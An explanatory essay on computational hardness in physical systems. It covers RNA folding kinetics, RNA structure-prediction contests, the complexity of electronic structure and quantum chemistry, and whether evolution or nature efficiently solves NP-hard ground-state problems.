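### Folding as the strand grows

Cells build RNA one base at a time, and the strand starts to fold before it is complete. A bacterial enzyme adds a few dozen bases per second, while a small helix can form in well under a millisecond. Early parts of the strand can therefore pair with each other before the cell adds later bases that could also pair with them. In the pair-counting model, the two best nested folds of GGAACCUU have equal energy, but a strand growing from the G end can form both G–C pairs before the first U is added.

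Large RNAs can also get stuck. The best-studied case is a ribozyme of about 400 bases from *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism. Around 2000, Rick Russell and Daniel Herschlag found that only about one molecule in ten folded directly into the active shape in the test tube. The rest fell into an inactive shape that took hours to refold. To track folding, experimenters take samples at intervals and add a short piece of RNA that only the active ribozyme cuts quickly. *Tracking Native Tetrahymena Ribozyme Folding with Fluorescence* explains that they also raise the magnesium concentration to stop further refolding during the measurement.

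*Cryo-EM reveals an entangled kinetic trap* shows that the inactive shape has most of the correct base pairs and contacts, but two parts of the strand cross the wrong way round. Much of the molecule has to come apart before they can change places. A model based only on the list of base pairs can hardly distinguish the two shapes, so the trap has little to do with the pairing problems in the hardness proofs.

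A smaller ribozyme, from the bacterium *Azoarcus*, has a similar problem. In the simulations of *Watching ion-driven kinetics of ribozyme folding and misfolding*, it became entangled when contacts at its edges formed before most of the others. At its estimated refolding rate of 0.29 per minute, half the trapped molecules escape in about 2.4 minutes.

Cells have proteins that help RNAs escape misfolded states. One of them, CYT-19, uses ATP to pull misfolded ribozymes apart so that they can fold again, much as some chaperones do with proteins. *ATP utilization by a DEAD-box protein during refolding* reports that CYT-19 used ATP faster when the *Tetrahymena* ribozyme was misfolded, and that this extra use declined at the same rate as the ribozyme refolded.

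For some RNAs, the outcome depends on speed even when they work normally. A riboswitch is a section of an RNA that binds a small molecule and turns a gene on or off by changing shape. In many bacterial riboswitches, binding has to happen before the enzyme building the RNA reaches a possible stopping point further along. Suppose the enzyme takes one second to get there and the small molecule binds at a rate of 0.1 per second. Only about 10% of the RNAs will have bound it in time, even if 99% would do so at equilibrium. In 2005 Kenneth Wickiser and colleagues at Yale found that a riboswitch in *Bacillus subtilis* needs a higher concentration of its small molecule than its binding strength would suggest, because binding does not have time to reach equilibrium. McCaskill's method can give the wrong answer for such an RNA even though it computes the equilibrium of a nested model exactly.

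### How accurately programs predict RNA shapes

The best evidence on accuracy comes from blind contests, in which researchers predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. Kretsch and colleagues assessed the RNA and DNA predictions in CASP16, the 2024 round of the main contest for molecular structures. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1, with 0.45 as the threshold for the correct overall fold. Contestants passed this threshold for 21 of 36 targets, but only two of those 21 lacked a template, a known structure with a similar shape. Programs generally predicted base pairs well but did worse on crossing pairs. After allowing for the available templates, Kretsch and colleagues found no significant improvement over earlier contests.

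In 2025 more than 1,700 teams entered a contest to predict RNA structures on Kaggle, a programming competition site. Lee, He and colleagues (2025), in *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*, compared the three best programs with a leading team of human experts on ten difficult RNAs. The programs averaged 0.491, 0.425 and 0.418, and the experts averaged 0.507. With so few targets, the difference was not statistically significant. The top program relied largely on searching for templates rather than deep learning.

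Newer programs may do better. Technology Networks' *New AI Tool Rivals AlphaFold 3 in Mapping RNA* reported in 2026 that the program RNAbpFlow found the correct overall fold for 12 of 14 RNAs, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3. But its developers ran the test themselves, and the program takes as input the base pairs, which are part of the answer. CASP (2026) stated that deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA and DNA, and that both approaches failed badly without related structures. It scheduled the results of its 2026 round for 29 November.

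These failures do not show that NP-hardness limits prediction. Miao and Westhof (2026), in *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, describe an RNA with 27 base pairs, of which the standard program RNAfold recovers only 11. RNAfold finds the exact minimum of its nested energy model, so its search has not failed. IPknot, which allows crossing pairs, also recovers only 11. Nithin, Pilla and Kmiecik (2026), in *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, note that refining a poor prediction by molecular simulation rarely corrects its overall shape. They conclude that programs lack information about how helices fit together, and that more searching alone would not solve this.

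Related sequences from other organisms can supply some of that information. When two bases pair, a mutation in one often occurs with a matching mutation in the other. These matching mutations can reveal pairs, including crossing pairs, without calculating energy. In CASP16, accuracy on crossing pairs rose with the number of related sequences but did not depend on the length of the RNA. OLE, a long RNA with no useful template, had many known relatives, and several groups predicted its overall fold correctly.

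## Electrons in molecules: hardness below the level of atoms

The models of proteins and RNA in the earlier sections take the forces between atoms as given. Those forces come from the electrons, and calculating them is another ground-state problem. Even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times heavier than an electron, so chemists usually treat the nuclei as fixed points and look for the lowest energy the electrons can have around them. This is the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Adding the electric repulsion between the nuclei gives the total energy of the arrangement. Repeating the calculation for other arrangements maps the molecule's energy landscape, and its slope gives the force on each nucleus. For two hydrogen nuclei, the total energy is lowest when they are 0.074 nanometres apart, the bond length of a hydrogen molecule.

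### The size of an exact description

Electrons occupy orbitals, patterns in space that can each hold one electron with spin up and one with spin down. A configuration is a list of the occupied orbitals. The ground state is usually a combination of many configurations, and an exact description must give each one its own weight.

The standard hard example is the iron–molybdenum cofactor, or FeMoco, a cluster of metal atoms in nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used model of the cofactor in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. The model has 76 orbitals and 113 electrons, 58 with spin up and 55 with spin down. There are about 1.25 × 10^17 ways to place the spin-up electrons and 2.9 × 10^18 ways to place the spin-down electrons, for a total of 3.6 × 10^35 configurations.

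Smaller clusters show how fast this number grows. A cluster with two iron atoms, modelled with 30 electrons in 20 orbitals, has 240 million configurations, and a computer can find its ground state exactly. A cluster with four iron atoms, modelled with 54 electrons in 36 orbitals, has about 9 × 10^15 configurations, and storing one weight for each would take about 70 million gigabytes.

A spin glass also has exponentially many arrangements, but its ground state is one of them, so a list of N signs describes it. The ground state of a system of electrons can take exponentially many numbers just to write down.

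### The local Hamiltonian problem and QMA

The Hamiltonian of a quantum system is the formula for its energy. *Complexity classification of local Hamiltonian problems*, by Cubitt and Montanaro, defines the k-local Hamiltonian problem for n qubits, quantum bits that can each be in a combination of 0 and 1. The energy is a sum of terms that each involve at most k qubits. The input also gives two energies, a and b, and a guarantee that the lowest energy is either at most a or at least b. The task is to decide which. The gap between a and b may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n.

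Quantum spins can be frustrated in a way that ordinary ones cannot. The Heisenberg interaction favours opposite spins. A pair with one spin up and the other down has an energy of −1, but a suitable combination of up–down and down–up has an energy of −3. In a row of three spins, the middle one can't fully share such a combination with both neighbours, so the lowest energy is −4 instead of −6. If the spins could only point up or down, the row could satisfy both interactions.

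Alexei Kitaev proved that the local Hamiltonian problem is complete for the class QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. A problem is in QMA if a quantum computer can check a proposed solution, given as a quantum state, in polynomial time. For the local Hamiltonian problem, the proposed solution is a low-energy state. The computer can estimate the energy by measuring the Hamiltonian's terms on copies of the state, so it doesn't need a list of the state's weights.

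A quantum computer can also check an ordinary written solution, so QMA contains all of NP. A fast quantum algorithm for a QMA-complete problem would give fast quantum algorithms for every problem in NP and for many that may be harder. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, QMA-hard problems have no fast algorithm on either quantum or ordinary computers.

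Cubitt and Montanaro worked out which kinds of interaction between two qubits make the problem hard. If the interaction strengths can vary freely, the Heisenberg interaction is enough for QMA-completeness. But their general classification lets any two qubits interact at any distance, which is unrealistic for a physical material. Electrons in a molecule are even more restricted, because they all repel one another by the same law.

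### A puzzle encoded in magnetic fields

Most calculations in chemistry avoid the exponential list of weights by using density functional theory, which works with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012) explains that the ground-state density determines the electric potential of the nuclei, so in principle the density contains all the necessary information. The difficulty is in the universal functional, a rule, the same for every molecule, that takes a density and gives the lowest energy of motion and mutual repulsion that electrons with this density can have. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) says that chemists have developed hundreds of approximations to this functional.

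Schuch and Verstraete (2007) proved in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* that computing the universal functional accurately is QMA-hard. They used the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between neighbouring sites on a grid and two electrons on the same site repel each other. If the repulsion is strong and there are as many electrons as sites, each site holds one electron, only the spins remain free, and neighbouring spins have a Heisenberg interaction.

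The grid is uniform, so the magnetic fields, set separately at each site, have to encode the problem. Suppose three spins are in a row and a strong field acts on the middle one. The field almost fixes that spin, but the outer two can still influence each other slightly through it. By choosing the direction of the field, Schuch and Verstraete could control this influence and build the interactions of a QMA-complete problem.

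Anyone who could compute the universal functional could find this system's ground-state energy in polynomial time by adjusting the density to lower the energy, because the search would not get stuck in a false minimum. A fast method for computing the functional would therefore solve every problem in QMA quickly.

Real molecules lack the fields used in this proof. Their electrons move mainly in the electric field of the nuclei, and a laboratory magnet applies nearly the same field to the whole molecule. The theorem also requires an error that shrinks as the number of electrons grows. Schuch and Verstraete note that much lower accuracy is usually enough in practice, and that density functional theory is highly successful.

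Hartree–Fock, an older method, looks for the lowest-energy state in which the electrons fill a single set of orbitals. Schuch and Verstraete proved that this problem is NP-complete by encoding a two-layer spin glass, which Barahona had shown to be hard. Each spin becomes a pair of orbitals sharing one electron, and the orbital it occupies represents up or down. Whitfield and colleagues proved that density functional theory remains NP-complete in the worst case even with an approximate potential. Chemists still run both methods every day, starting from a guess and improving it until it stops changing. Like a soap film, such a calculation can settle in a local minimum.

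Another shortcut is to keep only a small table describing pairs of electrons, which is enough to determine the energy exactly. Checking whether such a table could come from a real many-electron state is also QMA-complete. According to *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* (2018), methods that enforce only some of the necessary conditions give useful results in many cases.

### A puzzle encoded in the orbitals

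Chemists have to compute with a finite set of orbitals, called a basis. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the basis is part of the input, finding the lowest energy within it for a fixed number of electrons is QMA-complete, even without magnetic fields.

They encoded the puzzle in the shapes of the orbitals. Each orbital is a sum of widely separated rounded blobs, called Gaussians. If the puzzle requires two orbitals to interact, one blob from each sits close to the other, and the distance between them sets how easily an electron moves from one orbital to the other. All other blobs are far apart. Each orbital also has one much narrower blob, which raises the energy when two electrons share the orbital. The result closely approximates a Hubbard model with whatever connections the puzzle needs.

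Ordinary chemistry programs also build orbitals from Gaussians, but they choose Gaussians that describe electrons around atoms. The electrons in this proof have no nuclei around them and stay in the chosen orbitals only because the problem requires it. Real electrons would leave. O'Gorman and colleagues acknowledge that their basis is artificial. They leave open whether the problem is still hard when the basis describes the true ground state well, or when the only outside force on the electrons is the pull of nuclei at fixed positions.

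Those two conditions describe what chemists calculate. If QMA problems are hard, the proofs rule out a fast method that works for every electric and magnetic field, or for every basis, but they do not show that any family of real molecules is hard.

### Why most molecules are easy to compute

The standard accurate method for ordinary molecules is coupled cluster theory. It starts from a Hartree–Fock state and adds corrections for two, three or more electrons moving together. Treating larger groups brings the result closer to the exact answer but takes more computation. The most widely used version, CCSD(T), includes pairs fully and threes approximately. In its basic form, the computation it needs grows polynomially, as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by 128.

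Newer versions need much less computation because an electron's detailed motion depends mostly on nearby electrons. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested such a version on alkanes, which are chains of carbon and hydrogen. For chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, the computing time grew almost in proportion to length. For chains of 2 to 20 carbons, the error in the calculated heat of formation, compared with measured values, stayed constant per carbon. Similar programs can treat pieces of proteins with thousands of electrons on a few computer cores.

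The hardness theorems concern the error in the total energy, which grows with the number of atoms if the error per atom is constant. Lee and colleagues therefore also examined how quickly the error falls with more computation. For a nitrogen molecule, the results suggested that computing time grows only as a power of the accuracy required. If this also holds for large molecules, the total energy can be computed to within a fixed error in polynomial time.

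This evidence is strongest for molecules in which one configuration dominates, including many biological molecules. For materials with stronger interactions between electrons, Lee and colleagues relied mainly on simplified models. In one test, a tensor network, the tool that Tindall and colleagues used to simulate spin glasses, handled up to 1,000 quantum spins on a cubic lattice in nearly linear time, with almost constant error per spin. Testing how quickly the error shrinks with more computation would have taken too much computing time in three dimensions.

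### The search for an exponential quantum advantage

Many papers had suggested that quantum computers would find molecular ground states exponentially faster than ordinary computers. The usual algorithm, quantum phase estimation, measures the energy of a state in polynomial time, but the probability that it returns the ground-state energy is the square of the overlap between the starting state and the ground state. If this probability is one in a million, the algorithm has to run about a million times.

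An exponential advantage therefore requires a family of molecules whose ground states are easy for a quantum computer to prepare but exponentially hard for ordinary methods to compute. Lee and colleagues looked for signs of this in iron-sulphur clusters. The probability for the best single configuration fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about 10⁻⁷ for FeMoco.

They also studied a method that starts with an easy system and slowly changes it into the desired one. Even for a small model with two iron atoms, the estimated time varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting system. To make this step faster than phase estimation, they had to start from a system that already included the interactions among 20 of the model's 24 qubits.

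Ordinary methods can find a better starting state, but a method that does this well may also be able to compute the energy. Lee and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of an exponential advantage across chemistry. They did not prove that one is impossible, or rule out smaller speedups or advantages in other tasks, such as simulating how electrons move over time.

Zhai and colleagues later found a single configuration of FeMoco whose overlap with their best approximate ground state was about 0.45. They obtained it by using different orbitals for spin-up and spin-down electrons and ranking hundreds of candidates with ordinary methods. A quantum computer starting from this configuration would need only a few runs to find an energy very close to the lowest. But the same ranking let Zhai and colleagues estimate the energy without a quantum computer.

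### Iron clusters in enzymes

FeMoco is difficult because it has many competing low-energy states. Each of its seven iron atoms has several unpaired electrons, which act together as one large spin. Neighbouring irons tend to have opposite spins, but not all of them can, so the cluster is frustrated like a very small spin glass. There are 35 ways to arrange the spins. For each, there are 18 ways to choose which three irons carry an extra electron, and each extra electron can occupy one of five orbitals. This gives 35 × 18 × 5³ = 78,750 candidate low-energy states.

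Zhai and colleagues started a quick calculation from each of these and kept the 24 best results for each spin arrangement, 840 in all. They ranked these with increasingly accurate versions of coupled cluster theory until only a few remained for the most demanding calculations. They also used the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a chain-shaped tensor network that becomes more accurate as its tables grow. The two methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is good evidence that both are right.

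The usual target is chemical accuracy, an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of this size in the energy barrier changes a reaction's predicted speed by a factor of about five. For FeMoco's total energy, it amounts to one part in 14 million. Zhai and colleagues gave an uncertainty of 1.25 kilocalories per mole, but that figure relies on an extrapolation that no theory guarantees. Their strict upper limit on the energy was nearly 9 kilocalories per mole above the estimate.

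The DMRG calculations took about 2.8 million core-hours. With ideal use, the Frontier supercomputer would finish them in less than a minute. Reaching the same accuracy without extrapolation would take an estimated 23 hours.

A failed calculation doesn't necessarily mean that a molecule is hard. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) checked published DMRG energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. One was too high by at least 31.8 thousandths of a hartree, or 20 kilocalories per mole. Their own DMRG runs could settle at either the higher or the lower energy, and passed the program's usual test for completion in both cases. Much smaller tables could represent the lower-energy state, so the program had enough capacity but had become stuck in a local minimum.

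### Quantum computers and FeMoco

Estimates of how many operations a quantum computer would need for FeMoco have fallen sharply. For an older model with 54 orbitals, *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) reports that the number of the most resource-intensive operations dropped from about 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^8. The number of error-corrected qubits rose from 111 to 1,137. Each of these consists of many physical qubits, so the machine would need far more qubits in total.

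*Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (2025) estimated the physical size and running time for standard qubits. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) made an estimate for cat qubits, which suppress one of the two main kinds of error. Koh and colleagues considered a trapped-ion machine.

| Estimate | Type of qubit | FeMoco, 54 orbitals | FeMoco, 76 orbitals |
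|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* | standard | 3.2 million qubits, 2.7 hours | 4.5 million qubits, 8.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | cat qubits | 6,808 qubits, 23.6 hours | 7,462 qubits, 3.3 days |
| Koh and colleagues | trapped ions | not estimated | 15.7 million qubits, 1.4 days |

Kroell and most of her colleagues work for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits. Their low figures assume that the error that cat qubits suppress occurs at a rate of only about 10⁻¹⁶. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹, the smaller model would need about 12,000 qubits. Because ordinary computers can now estimate FeMoco's energy, Kroell and her colleagues treat the molecule as a benchmark, not as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

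Koh and colleagues compared the costs of ordinary and quantum calculations for seven systems, assuming about 4 cents an hour for an ordinary processor core and $7,000 an hour for the quantum computer. The quantum price is what a 36-qubit machine costs to reserve today, so it is optimistic for a machine with millions of qubits. Ordinary computers were cheaper for six of the seven systems. For FeMoco, the quantum computer would break even at between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how one extrapolates the ordinary calculations.

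The size of a molecule's model was a poor guide to its difficulty. The break-even price was about $170 an hour for a four-iron cluster with 36 orbitals, but 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals, because ordinary methods handled the larger system easily.

### When electrons are not in their ground state

The electrons in most ordinary molecules do reach their ground state. The next electronic state is often several electronvolts higher, and at room temperature 4 electronvolts is about 155 kT, so heat almost never excites them. But as with soap films, this need not hold for every possible system. Electrons that encoded a QMA-complete problem would probably get stuck above the ground state.

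In FeMoco, several spin arrangements have nearly the same energy. In a larger model with 404 orbitals, Zhai and colleagues found a gap of about 1.6 kilocalories per mole between the lowest two. If these were the only states, about 6% of the molecules would be in the higher one at room temperature. Experiments on the iron atoms show an unusual change with temperature, consistent with such a mixture. Predicting how the cluster behaves therefore requires averaging over several states, which matters more than finding the lowest one.

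The reactive form of cytochrome P450 also has two states with different total spins and nearly equal energies, and both affect how it reacts. Calculating only the ground state would miss part of its chemistry.

Electrons can also stay in a state of much higher energy. An isolated oxygen molecule stays in its lowest excited state for about an hour, because returning to the ground state requires a change of spin that rarely happens. In water, collisions shorten this to a few microseconds, which is still long enough for the excited oxygen to damage a cell.

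## What the cases have in common: nature does not solve the hard instances

Soap films, proteins, magnets, RNA strands and electrons all suggest the same argument, which Bringsjord and Taylor made for soap films. In its general form, it makes three claims about a family of physical systems:

1. Finding the lowest-energy arrangement is an NP-hard problem for the family.
2. Every system in the family reaches its lowest-energy arrangement in polynomial time.
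3. A computer can simulate every system in the family with only polynomial slowdown.

If all three claims are true, P equals NP. To solve any puzzle in NP, one could translate it into a system from the family, simulate the system until it settles, and read off the answer. For example, if a system of size n settles in time proportional to n², and simulating a process of length t takes t³ steps, the simulation takes about n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial.

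The conclusion depends slightly on the type of computer. Heat moves a system at random, so the simulation may need random numbers, but Aaronson cites strong evidence that an ordinary program can do without them with a polynomial slowdown. If the simulation needs a quantum computer, the conclusion is only that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and nobody knows whether that would make P equal to NP. For a QMA-hard family, the conclusion is that quantum computers can solve every problem in QMA in polynomial time. Most researchers believe all these conclusions are false.

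The argument would still work if the systems succeeded only occasionally. If each run has a 1% chance of ending in the ground state, 459 runs give a 99% chance that at least one does, and comparing the final energies shows which run did best. The argument requires only that the chance of success shrink no faster than polynomially as the systems grow.

### Which claim fails in each system

All three claims must be about the same family. A hardness proof usually covers a wide family that includes systems designed to encode puzzles, while the evidence that nature succeeds quickly comes from a much narrower one. Biochemists have observed fast folding in natural proteins and some designed ones, but nobody has proved that finding the ground state is hard for those proteins alone. If the family also includes chains that encode packing puzzles, there is no evidence that all its members fold quickly.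 Similarly, most ordinary molecules reach their electronic ground state, but the QMA-hardness proofs use magnetic fields or orbitals that those molecules lack.

A soap film can miss the shortest network between just four pegs, and cooling does not bring a three-dimensional spin glass to equilibrium, so the claim that nature quickly solves the problem is false in both cases. The problems for flat spin glasses without a field and for nested RNA folds are not hard, because fast algorithms exist for them.

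| System | Hard problem | Easy special cases | What the process reaches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap film | Shortest network between pegs | Three or four pegs | A local minimum, sometimes the shortest network | Films on six pegs formed some networks 4–7% too long |
| Lattice protein chain | Fold with the lowest energy | Chains in which only near neighbours interact | The ground state, for some sequences | At least 30 of 200 random 27-bead chains folded quickly in simulations |
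| Real protein | Lowest energy under typical formulas | None proved, but natural sequences may be one | Probably the most stable shape in most small proteins, a metastable one in others | Small proteins refold from different starting shapes, but alpha-lytic protease is less stable folded than unfolded |
| Spin glass | Ground state in three dimensions, or on a flat lattice in a field | Flat lattice without a field, or all bonds positive | States that keep ageing | No experiment has reached equilibrium below the freezing temperature |
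| RNA or DNA strand | Best fold when pairs may cross | Nested folds | The working fold or a long-lived misfolded one | About nine in ten *Tetrahymena* ribozymes misfolded at first in the test tube |
| Electrons in a molecule | Lowest energy with arbitrary fields or orbitals | None proved, but molecules with one dominant configuration are easy in practice | The ground state, in most ordinary molecules | The next state is often more than 100 kT higher, so heat rarely excites the electrons |

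Protein folding can therefore be NP-hard even though it happens in every cell. Each cell folds only a few thousand of the infinitely many chains that a hardness proof covers.

### The dilemma for a hard family

Suppose P and NP differ, and take any family of systems that a computer can simulate efficiently. If every member reaches its ground state in polynomial time, finding the ground states of that family is not NP-hard. If finding them is NP-hard, some members must take longer or settle in other states.

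In *Local minima in quantum systems* (2023), Chen, Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for quantum systems. If a quantum computer can simulate nature efficiently but can't find every ground state, then nature can't either, and cooling will leave some systems in local minima. They argue that the ground state of such a system is physically irrelevant because no experiment ever observes it.

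Chen and colleagues define a local minimum as a state whose energy cannot be lowered by any small disturbance from a cold heat bath. If the definition allowed only small reversible operations instead, almost every random state would count as an approximate local minimum, including states that real cooling would quickly leave. They proved that, under the heat-bath definition, a quantum computer can always find an approximate local minimum in polynomial time by imitating cooling.

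They also designed a family of two-dimensional systems whose ground states encode the results of quantum computations, and proved that the only local minima of these systems are their ground states. The cooling algorithm therefore finds the ground states efficiently. An ordinary computer that could do the same could also simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which most researchers think is impossible. Nature can thus quickly solve some problems that are probably hard for ordinary computers. This is consistent with the dilemma, because an ordinary computer probably cannot simulate these systems efficiently. It also gives no reason to think that nature can solve NP-complete problems efficiently, since no known quantum algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

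We cannot use the dilemma to draw conclusions about a single molecule. It does not identify which members of a hard family fail to reach their ground states, or how large they must be to fail. Every protein shorter than 10,000 amino acids could reach its lowest-energy shape without contradicting any of the theorems. A protein that folds in a millisecond has not necessarily reached its global energy minimum. The theorems also do not rule out that natural folding is a search for the global minimum. Unger and Moult concluded that it cannot be, but such a search only has to succeed for the chains found in cells.

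### Does selection move the hard search into evolution?

If natural proteins fold quickly because evolution selected sequences that do, evolution first had to find those sequences. Evolution is also a physical process, so it too should be unable to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Explaining fast folding by selection may therefore only move the difficulty from folding to evolution.

Choosing the best action is intractable in general, so several theories of the mind propose that evolution has equipped us with quick rules that work well in our environment. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) objected to these theories by proving that finding a suitable set of quick rules is also NP-hard. Their proof uses the puzzle about sets of three numbers that Garey and colleagues had translated into arrangements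 of pegs. A mind that searches through all its options is easy to specify, but it faces an intractable problem whenever it has to act.

A similar result exists for proteins. Pierce and Winfree studied a common version of protein design in which the backbone shape is fixed and the designer chooses an amino acid for each position. The energy is a sum of terms for pairs of positions, and the task is to find the sequence with the lowest energy.

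Map colouring shows why this can be hard. Let each country on a map be a position in the protein, and let each position hold one of three amino acids, which stand for colours. Two neighbouring countries add 1 to the energy if they have the same amino acid, and all other pairs add nothing. A sequence has zero energy only if all neighbouring countries have different colours, and deciding whether such a sequence exists is NP-complete.

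This example requires the freedom to choose the energy of every pair. Winfree notes in *Erik's Molecular Computation* that the hardness result treats the energy function as part of the input, and suggests that design programs could exploit specific properties of real protein energies. Exact programs can already find provably optimal designs among as many as 10^234 combinations of amino acids and side-chain positions.

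How hard a problem is also depends on its exact formulation. *On the computational complexity of sequence design problems* compares two standard ways to design a sequence for a given shape. The "canonical" method, which fixes the number of each type of amino acid in advance, is intractable. The "grand canonical" method lets these numbers vary, and an efficient algorithm solves it exactly. In a model with only H and P beads, the second method resembles finding the ground state of a magnet with all-positive bonds in a field, which is also easy. However, a sequence with low energy in the intended shape may have even lower energy in another, so a sequence found by either method may not fold as intended.

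Evolution does not have to solve any of these problems. It has no fixed target shape, and a protein can be useful without having the lowest possible energy, as long as it folds and works well enough for the organism to survive and reproduce. Evolution can also modify proteins that already fold instead of searching among all sequences. An algorithm for an NP-hard problem has to give the right answer for every input, but evolution may never find a protein for some task, in which case organisms manage without it or die out.

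*Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments* (2023) gives some idea of how far a working protein can be from the best sequence. The researchers fitted a model to data from the laboratory evolution of DHFR, an enzyme that cells need to make DNA. They then simulated evolution in the model from 1,600 random sequences of 186 amino acids, making the best of the 3,534 possible single substitutions at each step until none helped. Every run ended at the same sequence, which differs from the natural enzyme at 79 positions.

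If the model is accurate, DHFR has a landscape with few traps, and the natural enzyme works despite being far from the peak. But a model that is too simple could have a single peak even if the real landscape has many. The model may also be unreliable for most random sequences, because they are very different from those in the experiment. The experiment selected for different conditions than nature does, so the 79 differences do not measure how far natural evolution fell short.

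Lowering the required standard does not necessarily make a search easy, because Rich and colleagues' theorem also covers rules that are merely good enough. But the theorem is about methods that work in every possible environment, and evolution only has to produce organisms that survive in some actual ones. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly" to both minds and evolution, though they consider this a direction for research and not yet an explanation.

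### When even a local peak is out of reach

Evolution may not reach even a local optimum. Biologists often describe it as climbing a fitness landscape, which is like an upside-down energy landscape with the fittest sequences at the peaks. In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev argued in *Genetics* that on some landscapes no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in polynomial time. Fitness would keep rising while selection slowly weakened. This is consistent with long-running evolution experiments, according to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*.

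Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, give a formula that shows how a climb can take a long detour. Suppose an organism has three genes, each of which can be 0 or 1, and its fitness is

−x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 2x₁x₂ + 4x₂x₃

The only peak is 111, with a fitness of 3. From 010, which has a fitness of −3, changing the third gene and then the first reaches the peak in two steps. But the path 010, 110, 100, 000, 001, 011, 111 also goes uphill, gaining 1 at each of its six steps.

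If genes do not interact, a climb with d genes takes at most d steps. If the interactions form a tree, with no closed loops, it takes at most d(d + 1)/2 steps. With arbitrary interactions between pairs of genes, finding even one local peak is complete for the class PLS (polynomial local search). Most researchers believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering constructed landscapes where every uphill path from a particular starting point is exponentially long, so a process that makes one improvement at a time cannot reach a peak quickly from there. The genes form a chain of small groups, and each group interacts only with its neighbours. A computer can therefore find the highest peak in polynomial time by working along the chain. XOR-SAT also has solutions that are easy to compute but hard to reach through small changes.

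An exponentially long climb requires fitness differences of very unequal sizes. If the numbers in the fitness formula are whole numbers that grow only polynomially with the number of genes, each step raises fitness by at least 1 and the total gain is polynomial, so the number of steps is polynomial too. In Kaznatcheev and Volgering's construction, some of the numbers roughly double from one group of genes to the next. With 20 groups, or 160 genes, the largest is about 360 million.

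A real population could not follow such a path to the end. Chance outweighs selection when a fitness difference is much smaller than 1 divided by the population size, so the population would stop responding to the smallest improvements and might stay below a local peak for a simpler reason than computational complexity. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for quantum systems similarly covers only approximate local minima, and its time limit grows as the permitted error shrinks.

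These results make it less likely that evolution optimises proteins fully, but they do not make fast-folding proteins harder to explain. A population can acquire many useful proteins as its fitness increases, even if it never reaches a fitness peak.

### Intractability as a physical principle

Aaronson's NP Hardness Assumption holds, roughly, that no physical process can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. He suggested that physicists might one day treat it as a law of nature, like the second law of thermodynamics or the impossibility of sending signals faster than light.

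His evidence comes mainly from attempts to get around the limit. According to relativity, a traveller could leave a computer running, fly away at nearly the speed of light, and return to find that it had run for far longer than the trip took by the traveller's clock. But an exponential speedup of this kind takes an exponential amount of energy. Quantum computers also offer less than many people expected. They need about √N steps to search N possibilities without using any structure in the problem, so searching 2^100 possibilities still takes about 2^50, or 10^15, steps. Neither result excludes a faster method that exploits the problem's structure.

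The assumption would also constrain new physical theories. If true, it would rule out paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past, nonlinear corrections to quantum mechanics, and storage of real numbers with unlimited precision, because each would apparently allow someone to solve NP-complete problems quickly.

Wolfram, in *[NP completeness in] natural systems*, lists protein and DNA folding, the arrangement of electric charges on a sphere, and spin glasses as problems that are NP-complete in standard models. He suggests that true minima are probably very rare in nature, and that what we usually see is the result of how a system has changed over time.

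Aaronson's assumption allows nature to find any number of true minima, provided it cannot do so efficiently for every instance of an NP-hard problem. The assumption therefore does not imply that true minima are rare, and they could be rare without it. For example, cooling can miss the ground state of a random-field magnet even though a computer can find it quickly.

The evidence fits Aaronson's claim better than Wolfram's, since true minima seem to be common for electrons in molecules and for small proteins. Chen and colleagues also note that ground states of quantum systems are common in the laboratory, and suggest that many such systems may have no local minima other than the ground state. Wolfram's remark applies better to spin glasses. But experiments on soap films and proteins are not a strong test of Aaronson's assumption, because nobody has tried instances too large for a computer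 to solve.

One objection to the assumption is that physics is about finite systems, while complexity theory is about how the difficulty of problems grows with their size. Aaronson answers with a finite version: no physical procedure can decide in general whether a network of 10^8 sites contains 10^7 that are all linked to one another, if it must finish within 10^80 seconds and be right with a probability of at least two-thirds. OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not necessarily affect this version, because a method that took 2^√n steps would still need about 10^3,010 steps for n = 10^8.

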